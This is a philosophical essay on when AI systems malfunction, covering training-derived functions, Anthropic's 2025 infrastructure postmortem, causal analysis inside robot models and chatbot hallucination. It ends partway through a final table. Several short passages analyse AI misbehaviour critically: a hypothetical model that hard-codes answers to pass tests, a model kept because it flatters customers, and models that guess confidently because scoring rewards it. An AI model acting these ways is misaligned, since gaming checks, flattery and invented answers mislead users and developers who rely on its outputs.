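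### Right for the wrong reason

An error of justification can occur even when the answer is correct. Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from dogs, using photographs in which the wolves often stood in snow. They then used LIME, a technique that estimates which parts of an input most affected the result, and found that the classifier was relying on the background, so it could label a wolf in the snow correctly without having learned much about wolves.

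If the classifier is supposed to recognise wolves wherever they are, it has a malfunction in Jansen's sense even before it makes a mistake, because it lacks the disposition to recognise a wolf on grass. Using it only in snowy places would not be safe either, because it would tend to label dogs there as wolves.

An odd reason for a prediction is not always a sign of malfunction, however. A classifier might rely on some detail of the ears that no zoologist had noticed and be right in all the conditions of its use. Buda and colleagues still object to misjustified predictions in science, where researchers need to know why a result holds. Good reasons are therefore part of what a scientific model is for, or at least a constraint on how it should work, but someone sorting holiday photographs doesn't need to know why the labels are right.

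### Copies of a hosted model

People who use a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, do not have a copy of it. They send requests to a company's servers, which run the model and reply. The token might be a stored file of the model's numbers, a copy running on a particular group of chips, or the whole service. Stored files are normally identical, but running copies can differ because each depends on its settings, its hardware and the software that picks the next fragment of text.

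Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which running copies of Claude differed. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's replies worse.

From 5 August, one fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine change to how the company spread its traffic increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some people got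 many bad replies while others noticed nothing.

Another fault was a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to text fragments that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an answer to an English question. The setting affected three models from 25 August, and Anthropic reversed it on 2 September.

The remaining fault was in the compiler for those chips. Before choosing a fragment of text at random, Claude's software discards the least likely ones. To save time, it used an approximate method of finding the most likely fragments, which was supposed to make mistakes only about fragments that hardly mattered. The bug sometimes made it drop the most likely fragment. If "Paris" had a 95 per cent chance of coming next, for instance, the software might have to choose from the remaining 5 per cent. The same request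 might therefore succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models.

Floridi and colleagues' account covers the compiler bug. They consider correct source code that a faulty compiler translates wrongly, and they attribute the failure to the compiler. The compiler's copies also share a design, so none is worse than the others. One could treat the routing software and the wrong setting the same way. Anthropic attributed the problems to its infrastructure alone, so the model's trained weights were presumably as good as before.

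This argument supports the claim for each program taken separately, but people were using Claude as a running system. On a wrongly configured server, Claude was less reliable than on other servers at the same time, and less reliable than users could justifiably expect. That meets Floridi and colleagues' definition of dysfunction. Anthropic offered all the copies to users as the same model and meant them to perform equally well, which counts against treating the misconfigured ones as a different type.

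The incident strongly supports de Haas and Houkes on self-containedness, but its support on variation without design errors is weaker because the routing software and the compiler both contained mistakes. An earlier problem with Claude is better evidence for variation without design errors. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software on Google's chips sometimes lost the most likely fragment. Claude's code calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time, so different steps could give different results for which fragment was most likely. Anthropic later learned that the compiler was supposed to do this under its default settings. The failure came from the combination of Claude's code and the compiler's setting, though one can still say that Anthropic's engineers should have allowed for the setting.

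At first, users' complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's engineers needed to compare many replies from different servers, because a single bad reply could have come from a properly working copy of Claude.

### Finding the fault inside a model

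Anthropic's engineers could trace the faults to particular pieces of software because people had written those pieces for known purposes. A fault within the trained numbers is harder to find. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) considers robots controlled by a large trained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. After an accident, investigators want to know which parts of the model caused it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally, can often discover which concepts a model represents, but Ko argues that this does not identify the cause of a particular accident.

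He adapts a definition of causation from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. A set of internal components caused a failure if three conditions hold:

- the components had certain values, and the failure occurred;
- the failure would not have occurred if those values had been different and certain other components had kept the values they actually had;
- no smaller set of components meets the first two conditions.

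Holding other components fixed matters because a model may contain backups. If two people throw stones at a bottle and one stone smashes it, that throw caused the break, even though the other stone would have smashed the bottle a moment later.

In Ko's simulated example, a robot moves at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away, and coming within 0.3 metres counts as an accident. One component detects the person and calls for braking, a second suppresses the braking while the robot has a task, and a third speeds the robot up whenever it falls below its usual speed. The robot never brakes, and the accident happens after 1.7 seconds.

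An investigator who looked only at which concepts the robot's model represents would find that it had detected the person, but not why it failed to brake. Switching off the suppressor throughout doesn't prevent the accident. The robot brakes, but the third component counteracts the braking until the robot settles at 0.5 metres per second, and it gets too close after 3.3 seconds. If the investigator also keeps the third component idle, as it was in the actual accident, the robot stops in time. The suppressor therefore counts as a cause. Its "degree of responsibility" is 1/2, because the investigator had to change one component and hold one other fixed. With ten backups to hold fixed, it would be 1/11.

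The method requires a simulator that can replay the accident accurately, and Ko has not tested it on real robot models, which may have millions of components to search. The test case can also be unrealistic, because the robot's model would never leave the third component idle once the robot had slowed down. A repair has to deal with both components, although only the suppressor caused the accident.

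Even a perfect search of this kind would identify only causes, and a cause need not be faulty. The robot may need the component that speeds it up to finish its work on time. The suppressor may be useful too, if it stops the robot from braking every time someone walks past at a safe distance. An engineer could check an ordinary machine's drawings to see what each part was supposed to do. Training produces no such drawings, so an investigator who calls the suppressor faulty has to say where its function comes from.

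## Does training give a language model a function?

If a real robot had a brake-suppressing component like the one in Ko's example, training would have produced it, perhaps because earlier versions of the model stopped for every passer-by and scored badly. On an etiological account, that history may be enough to give the component a function. The same reasoning applies to a whole language model. If it answers questions as it does because training preserved that way of answering, then answering that way may be what it is supposed to do.

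Philosophers have developed this idea mainly to find out whether anything inside a language model has meaning. Teleosemantic theories, of which Millikan's is the best known, explain meaning through function. A frog's brain has a state whose function is to signal flies, so the state means that a fly is present, and it misrepresents if something else triggers it. On these theories, a model can't misrepresent anything unless its parts have functions, so the debate about meaning is partly about whether they do.

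### What gradient descent keeps

Pre-training scores a model on how well it predicts each fragment of a text. (Engineers call the fragments "tokens", in a different sense from the tokens of a type.) If the model gives probability *p* to the fragment that comes next, its error, or loss, is −ln *p*. Suppose the text begins "To be or not to". A model that gives "be" a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero.

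The software then calculates how the loss would change if each number in the model were slightly larger, and moves every number a little in the direction that reduces the loss. For a single number *w*, the rule is

new *w* = old *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* is the loss and *η* sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. After a great many repetitions, dispositions that lowered the loss have become stronger, and those that raised it have faded.

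Sometimes a disposition disappears even though it gave the right answers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a model to do modular addition, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The model first memorised its training examples, so it got all of those right but did badly on new sums. It later developed a general method, which treats numbers as positions on a circle, and then lost the memorised answers.

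### Is this selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein think the function of an arrangement of a model's weights is its role in reducing the loss. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in a direction that reduces the loss. They think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes set a standard for what counts as normal. This seems right, since a smith who deliberately improves a spoon still makes more spoons because the earlier ones worked.

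A more serious difference is that natural selection starts with many animals, some of which leave more offspring than others. A training run usually has one model, and each step overwrites its weights, so the old version never competes with the new one. Training looks more like filing a key until it turns in the lock. The key has its final shape because earlier shapes didn't work, but nobody chose it from a set of keys.

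Whether this matters depends on the etiological theory:

- Neander's theory of biological functions requires natural selection, so it gives a trained model no function.
- Millikan requires copying, but she counts trial-and-error learning as a kind of copying, because an animal repeats the behaviour that brought a reward.
- Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops the requirement of copying. A trait need only have done something that helped it last longer than an alternative within a population.
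- Nicholas Shea, whose theory many writers on AI follow, accepts natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to a system's own survival as sources of function.

Garson has in mind the connections between brain cells, which last or disappear without reproducing. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), he later defined a population as a set of individuals that affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. A single model in training is not a population by this definition, but its parts might be. In the experiment on addition, the memorised answers and the general method coexisted in the model for a time, and only the general method lasted. Whether the general method displaced the memorised answers is a question about that particular model. Garson intends his theory for living things, so he need not accept this extension.

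Shea's theory fits training most easily because it requires neither copies nor rivals. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, follows Shea and argues that learning resembles selection in the relevant way. Training preserves combinations of parameter values that have the right effects and changes those that have the wrong ones, so a model's dispositions exist partly because of what they did. That is a good reason to count training as a source of function, but it leaves open which effects were the "right" ones, and these change from one stage of training to the next.

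### Predicting the next fragment

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) determines what a system is supposed to do by looking for the results that helped establish its dispositions. A frog will snap at any small dark thing that flies past. Frogs have this disposition because those things were usually food, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed.

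Pre-training scores a model only on how well it predicts the next token of a text, even when the likeliest continuation is false. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the function of producing probable text, not true text.

Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model trained before the move still completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". It now fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

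The choice of standard affects how researchers should score their experiments. Chen and colleagues altered the internal states of two models so that they matched the true locations of cities less closely, and the models became worse at saying which country a city was in. The researchers marked the answers against real geography. Williams objects that both models had been trained only to predict text, so the researchers should have asked how probable the answers were. For example, he thinks "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", the actual capital. A model that reflected this could be doing what its training favoured.

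Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, reaches a similar conclusion about a model's parts. A word embedding is a list of numbers representing a word, and a program can learn embeddings by predicting missing words from the words around them. Using a version of teleosemantics based on how a system uses its representations, Mallory argues that embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. An embedding for "Australia" that lies close to the one for "Sydney" would then accurately describe how people use the two words, not where Australia's government sits.

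However, a system trained to predict text may need to keep track of other things to do so. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. Their best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. They then trained a separate program to predict from the model's internal states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers edited those states to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position.

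If training preserved this record of the board because it helped to predict moves, then the record's function is to track the board. The record can be wrong about a square, even though the model's overall task is only to predict the next move. An investigator looking for a fault inside a robot's model could likewise ask what a component contributed when training preserved it. Answering that requires evidence from the training run, because what the component does in an accident may differ from what it did during training.

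Pre-training rewards prediction, but Millière and Buckner (2026) warn in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that it is a fallacy to infer from this that predicting text is all a language model does. A model may learn to translate as a by-product, and later training optimises it for other functions.

### Winning the raters' approval

After pre-training, a language model continues text well but doesn't reliably follow instructions, so developers often tune it on human preferences. People compare several answers to the same request, usually by standards such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Developers train a second model to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

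Williams argues that preference tuning changes what the model is supposed to do. It weakens a disposition to give false answers because they are false, whereas pre-training weakens it only incidentally, if at all. If Poland's government moved to Kraków, a tuned model that still named Warsaw as the capital would therefore be failing at one of its tasks.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reach the same conclusion by distinguishing two levels of function. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next fragment of text. Its ultimate functions are the broader goals that prediction serves. Preference tuning can make producing true statements one of these functions, in which case a false statement is a failure even if the prediction was good.

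The distinction between proximate and ultimate functions is useful, but the two can conflict. If people often write that Sydney is Australia's capital, a tuned model that outputs "Canberra" may fulfill its ultimate function by giving a less likely continuation. It would be clearer to say that the tuned model's proximate function is to *choose* the next fragment, because there is no existing text for it to predict when it answers a new question.

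A harder problem is whether preference tuning favours truth or only what raters believe. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs as expressed in text and ratings. Suppose the raters all believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They will prefer the answer "Sydney", and training will strengthen the model's disposition to give it. Because the training depends on what the raters believe, a change in the facts would affect it only if their beliefs changed too.

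A defender of Williams can reply that every reward acts through some intermediate cause. The frog's disposition survived because flies nourished frogs, but a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Raters' beliefs are also usually true, often because the raters checked, which makes truth one of the causes of the model's dispositions. But approval was a cause in every case, even when the raters were wrong, so the history of the ratings supports "give answers that raters approve" at least as well as "give true answers".

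Millikan's idea of derived functions offers a way to choose between them. The developer collected the ratings to get truthful answers, so the model may inherit that function from the developer's intention, just as the first can opener got its function from its inventor's intention. The standard would then be the one most users would want, but it would no longer come from training alone.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also think a model can acquire a function for the length of a single conversation. A user might give it several examples that pair colour words with numerical colour codes, and then ask for the code for "cyan". The model's weights stay the same, but Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research suggesting that its processing works like a brief round of training. Even if it does, the examples haven't caused any disposition to persist. It seems simpler to say the user has told the model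 what to do.

### Passing the check

For some tasks, software can replace the raters. A developer can set mathematics problems with known answers, or ask for a program and run it on test cases. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the dispositions that led to the successful ones. This is closer to trial and error than pre-training is, because the model produces real alternatives and training favours some over others.

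Both this method and preference tuning commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the feedback is a score. Butlin contrasts it with supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output. In reinforcement learning, an output also affects what the system meets next, so an action can be worth taking for what it makes possible later. His example is a system that learned to play Atari video games by a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to

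*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

*R* is the reward it has just received, *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a move scores no points, had an estimated value of 2, and leads to a situation where the best action has an estimated value of 10. If *γ* is 0.9, the result is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so the estimate for the move rises even though it scored no points.

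Developers mostly train language models with other algorithms, but a step in a solution can likewise become more probable because of what it led to. The step can then have the function of leading to a correct result, even if nobody judged that step itself. Butlin argues that this kind of training can give a system goals as well as functions. A heart has a function but no goal, and he thinks the same is true of a system that has only learned to label pictures.

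The check may also reward something other than what the developer wanted. Suppose a developer wants a model to write a program that sorts dates, and tests the program on three lists. The model writes a program that recognises those three lists and prints stored answers. The program passes, and training strengthens the model's disposition to write such programs. On a strict historical reading, the model is supposed to pass tests, and it does. A customer who gets the wrong order for another list can rightly say that the program doesn't work, but to say that the model has also failed, she must appeal to what the tests were for.

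Identical behaviour can also have different histories. Butlin imagines a system trained by supervised learning to mimic one trained by reinforcement learning, and he denies that the mimic has the original's goals. Similarly, suppose a developer trains a small model to reproduce a large one's answers, and the small model repeats a wrong dose given by the large one. The large model has failed if its training favoured correct doses. The small one has done exactly what its training favoured, though a hospital that bought it would rightly not accept that as an excuse.

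### Words with functions of their own

A sentence can be faulty even if the model that produced it is not. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that the debate has relied too much on theories of mental states. To decide whether a model's words mean anything, we should use theories of language, and what words mean depends on a language that existed before the model.

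Grindrod applies Millikan's account of language to language models. According to Reynolds's *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), the key idea in that account is a word's stabilising function, which explains why people keep reproducing the word. People keep using the name "Warsaw" because it lets speakers and hearers coordinate on the same city. An ant that happened to trace the name in the sand would not be taking part in that practice, but a language model arguably is, since it learned the name from people who were using it for that purpose.

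If Poland moved its capital, "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" would be false even if the model's only function were to produce likely text. A printing press in perfect order can print the same falsehood. Grindrod's argument therefore explains how a model's output can be wrong without requiring the model to have a function of its own, so we can't use it to determine whether the model is faulty.

### Selection by customers

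People continue to choose between models after training ends. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that AI systems arguably undergo selection at least as much as other artefacts do, because people make so many choices in designing them. The market adds another kind of selection. A developer may train several versions, release the one that testers prefer, copy it onto thousands of chips and withdraw it when customers leave. The next version may reuse its methods and some of its data.

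Market selection among models resembles the history of spoons more closely than gradient descent does, because real variants compete for customers and chips, and the successful ones get copied. Training explains why a model has its dispositions, while sales explain why there are so many copies of it and why later models resemble it.

Commercial selection can turn a by-product into a function. Suppose a model learned to translate only because its pre-training text happened to include several languages. If translation firms then pay to use the model, and the developer keeps copying it for that reason, translating becomes a function of the later copies. Giving dosage advice may never become a function if only one small firm uses the model for it, because that firm's payments may not affect which version the developer keeps.

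Customers may also stay with a version because it flatters them, though no developer would advertise this. If the developer keeps that version because customers prefer it, flattery becomes one of its functions, much as drawing children back became a function of the phone game. A copy that stopped flattering people would then be malfunctioning in one respect, while giving better advice. Such claims are hard to establish, because customers also care about price, speed and reputation, and the developer may not know why they stayed.

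### One answer, several verdicts

Suppose one model has been through all of these processes, and its training included a geography quiz. Poland then moves its capital to Kraków, and few people hear about it. When asked for Poland's capital, the model answers "Warsaw".

| Source of the function | What the model is supposed to do | Verdict on "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Produce likely text | Success |
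| Preference tuning, if approval is what counted | Give answers that raters approve | Success, since most raters would still approve |
| Preference tuning, if truth is what counted | Give true answers | Failure |
| Reinforcement learning on the quiz, if the answer key is what counted | Match the key | Success, if the key is older than the move |
| Commercial selection | Give answers that keep customers | Success, until customers notice |

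Even the one failure in the table need not be a malfunction. All the training took place while Warsaw was the capital, and on historical accounts, whether a thing malfunctions depends on how it performs in conditions like those in which it was selected. Reynolds points out that after training, a change in the world can affect a model's answers only if the model has a live source of information, such as a search tool. If the model searches, finds the news and still answers "Warsaw", the change in conditions is no longer a reason to deny that it malfunctioned.

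There are two problems with ranking the functions by how recent they are. Recency may explain why an ostrich's wings no longer have the function of flight, and it would give preference tuning priority over pre-training. But developers often penalise a model during tuning if its probabilities drift too far from those it learned in pre-training, so they are still actively preserving some of the older dispositions. The ranking would also put commercial selection first, because it is more recent than either, and few people would accept that keeping customers matters more than telling them the truth.

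*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that we stop using training history to determine a system's function. On this view, a system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose, so a chatbot deployed to answer factual questions is supposed to answer them, whatever its training rewarded. Hurshman had argued that the parts of an opaque network can't get functions from engineers' intentions, because engineers have no beliefs about what those parts do. The paper offers Roman concrete as a counterexample. The concrete lasts in seawater because of minerals the Romans knew nothing about, but those minerals still had a function because they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. A component of a model can likewise malfunction by failing to contribute to the job people use the model for.

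This suits researchers who look inside models to predict and repair failures in current use. Training history is still the better guide to why a model says "Sydney" when the answer is "Canberra". Purposes can also conflict as much as training histories do. For example, a novelist who uses the same chatbot to write lines for a character who is bad at geography may want it to say "Sydney".

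## Is a false answer from a language model a malfunction?

Unlike the novelist, most people who ask a chatbot for Australia's capital want the truth. People commonly call a chatbot's confident false answer a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word for plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

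Nothing in the model had broken. It produced these three dates by the same procedure that language models use to give Einstein's birthday, which they seldom get wrong. The answers were useless, but it is unclear whether anything malfunctioned.

### The "bullshit" argument

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that chatbots produce "bullshit", a term they took from Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells his audience that the town's people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

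Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* restates the argument for a general audience. When Macbeth sees a dagger floating in the air, something has gone wrong, because his eyes normally show him what is in front of him. A chatbot, on this view, only ever produces humanlike text and is not trying to represent the world, whether its answer is true or false. If a chatbot's only purpose is to produce such text, a false answer is no more a malfunction than a true one.

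A language model produces false answers by the same process as true ones, but that process doesn't determine what the model is for. A stopped clock also does the same thing all day, yet it is broken even at the two moments when it is right, because we judge clocks by whether they keep time. Similarly, people who ask a chatbot a question judge it by its answer.

Companies also offer chatbots to answer customers' questions. *Your chatbot, your responsibility?* (Davis, 2025) describes a customer who asked Air Canada's chatbot in 2022 about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot linked to the airline's policy but implied that people could claim the lower fare after travelling, which the policy did not allow. The airline had put the chatbot on its website to answer such questions, so it failed at its job, regardless of what kind of program wrote the answer.

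*Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge 2025) also answers the bullshit argument with theories of function, including Wright's and the ICE theory of Houkes and Vermaas. The ICE theory does seem to help here. Developers present chatbots as a way to get answers, users pass the practice on, and everyone has evidence that it often works. That is enough to ascribe the function of answering questions to a chatbot, even if its model does so by predicting text.

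Fisher has a different objection. If a language model has no mental states, it can't say things or be indifferent to their truth the way Frankfurt's bullshitter is, just as the wind in the trees may make a sound like "shhh" but isn't telling anyone to be quiet. She therefore proposes a definition that a mindless machine could meet: a model bullshits if it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with a statement whose truth it has not assessed.

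On this definition, bullshitting is avoidable. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it produced a detailed story in which he emerged soaked and smiling. A month later, the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher suspected that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. Two replies are weak evidence of that, since chatbots generate text partly at random, but the second shows that ChatGPT could respond to the prompt without inventing a story.

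### Does a model represent truth at all?

Mácha argues in *Language Without Propositions* (2026) that a bullshitter could tell the truth if he wanted to, whereas a language model has no concept of truth and so can't disregard it. The model represents the fragments of a sentence, but not the whole sentence as something that can be true or false. Mácha calls this the truth representation problem.

A language model can repeat falsehoods from its training text, such as the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. But Mácha thinks a model trained only on truths could still combine familiar patterns into a false statement. He objects to the word "hallucination" partly because it suggests a rare lapse in a sound system, when he thinks the fault is in the basic design.

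If he is right, every copy of the model has the same design error. But a design is flawed only relative to a purpose, and a model that only has to predict text may not need to represent truth. Some evidence also counts against his claim. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answers were correct. This signal is not a representation of truth, but later training could teach the model to use it.

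### Bug, error or issue?

*How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) rejects all the popular metaphors for chatbots' false answers and recommends plain words such as "inaccurate" and "wrong". Hallucinations are conscious perceptual experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. Some writers prefer "confabulation", which means unknowingly filling a gap in memory, but a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. "Bullshit" implies an agenda, which a chatbot does not have.

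They also classify false answers as "issues", their term for any problem with developing or using software. They define a bug as something that makes software run in a way its programmers didn't intend, and an error as a more general flaw in how people developed it. Fine-tuning is supposed to make a chatbot accurate, but nobody could expect it to remove every mistake, so developers design the system to work most of the time.

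This view is sensible for a single false answer, since a missile in working order can also miss. But a buyer can't tell from a word as broad as "issue" whether the product is faulty. If accuracy is one aim of fine-tuning, a chatbot is dysfunctional when it is wrong much more often than users can justifiably expect.

Hicks and his colleagues suggested that a chatbot might even count as intending to deceive, because its developers designed it to seem like a person. Pantsar and Fabry reply that this shifts the discussion from the chatbot's mistakes to its developers' intentions. Their reply is fair in a debate about bullshit, but the developers' intentions may be relevant to malfunction because they help determine what the chatbot is for.

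Whether a model's answer is wrong depends on the standard used. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala that defines a fact as a statement belonging to the source of the training documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The definition is convenient for proving theorems, but a user would not call a true answer a failure just because it isn't in Wikipedia.

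*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) defines a hallucination as a statement that the available evidence doesn't support. By this definition, a dosage adviser hallucinates if it invents a dose that happens to be correct, but not if it repeats a misprint from a reliable table. Users have reason to care about both truth and evidence, because a patient needs the correct dose and a hospital needs an adviser whose correct answers don't depend on luck.

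### Why training produces false answers

Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training leads to false answers even if every training document is true. Their proof compares writing a statement with judging whether a statement is valid. One can turn any language model into a judge by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. If the judge often gets it wrong, the model must often write falsehoods. In their simplest case,

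error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

|*V*| is the number of valid statements, |*E*| is the number of plausible false ones, and *δ* measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text at the chosen cut-off. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. If the judge is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the last two terms together come to 1 percentage point, the model's error rate is at least 19 per cent.

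Birthdays are hard for a language model to learn because they follow no pattern. A model can learn a famous person's birthday from many documents, but it may see a less famous person's only once, in an obituary. The number of facts that appear once gives an estimate of how many don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pre-training.

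"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that false answers are not inevitable for every system. A program could look up answers to a fixed list of questions, use a calculator for sums and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text. Pre-training pushes a model's calibration error, *δ*, towards zero because a model whose probabilities are too high or too low can improve its score by adjusting them. When the facts cannot be learned, a model with a small *δ* must produce some falsehoods. If its only function is to predict text, it produces these falsehoods because it performs that function well.

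A language model that has never seen a person's birthday lacks the information to give it, just as the hospital lacked information when predicting which patients would return. That lack may be unavoidable, but the model can still avoid a false answer by replying "I don't know".

### The reward for guessing

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

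Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or no answer earns nothing. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of being right, a guess is worth

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points

on average, and silence is worth 0. Guessing pays however small the chance of success. Now suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. The same guess is worth

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points.

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and not answering scores 0, a model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, for answering. This is above 0 only when *p* is above 75 per cent. To set the threshold at *t* instead, the penalty for a wrong answer should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so a threshold of 90 per cent needs a penalty of 9 points.

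The effect on a whole test can be large. Suppose two models each know the answers to 700 out of 1,000 questions and have a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One replies "I don't know" to those 300, while the other guesses and gets 60 of them right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without penalty | Score with 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 700 | 0 | 300 | 700 | 700 |
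| Guessing | 760 | 240 | 0 | 760 | 40 |

A developer who uses a score that doesn't penalise wrong answers will keep the model that guesses. By that standard the model is correctly built, because the developer's choice favoured guessing. The standard itself is mistaken, which is a design error. But a model that invents 240 answers is still a poor assistant for anyone who needs to rely on them. Users didn't choose the scoring rule and usually don't know about it.

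The answers about Kalai's birthday are harder to excuse because, whatever the tests had rewarded, the model failed to follow the prompt's instruction to reply only if it knew.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions for each test question. A model that guessed with a 20 per cent chance of success would then fail by a standard it had been given. They also point out that if the threshold is unstated, no single model will be best for everyone, unless it is always right. Someone trying to remember the name of a film may welcome a guess, however uncertain, whereas a nurse may want a dose only if the model is 99 per cent sure, which implies a penalty of 99 points for a wrong answer. One model could serve both if the instructions included the threshold and the model could estimate how likely its answers were to be right.

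### One invented case, two tools

Suppose a model writes a convincing paragraph about a court case, *Harlow v. Western Ferries*, that never took place. The paragraph names a judge and quotes the ruling. One company uses the model in a story-writing tool, and another uses it in a legal research tool.

In the story-writing tool, the paragraph may suit a novelist's courtroom scene. Kalai and colleagues say that later training should stop a model from producing confident falsehoods, except in fiction. *Language Without Propositions* also acknowledges that fluency can matter more than accuracy in fiction. If the novelist had asked for an imaginary case, a real one might even be a worse result.

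In the legal research tool, the same paragraph is a failure, because the tool is supposed to find decisions that courts actually made. Its fluent style makes the failure worse by making the invention harder to spot. Scientific American describes a lawyer who got into trouble in 2023 after using ChatGPT for a brief that turned out to cite nonexistent cases.

That lawyer was using a general chatbot, which people use for both fiction and research. Fisher's distinction between prompts separates a request for cases to cite in a brief, which is a request for facts, from a request for a courtroom scene, which is not. The same chatbot can therefore fail at the first and succeed at the second with identical words. If the lawyer had used a tool sold only for writing stories, the invented cases would not have been a malfunction, because legal research would have been an accidental use of that tool.

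Story-writing tools can still make a kind of factual mistake. If the prompt includes earlier chapters in which the judge is a widow, and the tool gives her a husband, it has contradicted the prompt. Kalai and colleagues call this an "intrinsic" hallucination. Inventing the judge is fine, but the novelist can justifiably expect the tool to keep her story consistent.

### What an error rate counts

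To show that a tool is dysfunctional, one usually needs to know how often it fails. DataEthics summarises a test from early 2025 in which the BBC examined AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The assistants have changed a great deal since then, so the results are not a guide to current models, but they show how much depends on what a test counts:

- 19 per cent of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates.
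- 13 per cent of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the original.
- 51 per cent of all the answers had significant problems of some kind, which included missing context and opinion presented without a clear distinction from fact.

A critic could quote the last figure and a developer the first, both from the same test. Someone who wanted an accurate date would care most about factual errors, while a journalist checking a quotation would care about the 13 per cent. An error rate also means little without the share of questions the model didn't answer. In the invented test above, the cautious model was never wrong, but it left nearly a third of the questions unanswered.

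The acceptable rate of false answers depends on which ones are avoidable. A legal research tool can look up each case in a database before showing it to a lawyer, so lawyers can justifiably expect almost no invented cases, but not the same certainty about how a judge is likely to rule. Searching doesn't remove every false answer. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing conclusive, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing.

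### Dysfunction, design error or neither

The verdict on the invented court case changes with the description of what the system is for.

| Function | Verdict on the invented case |
|---|---|
| Produce likely text | Neither, because an invented case can be likely text |
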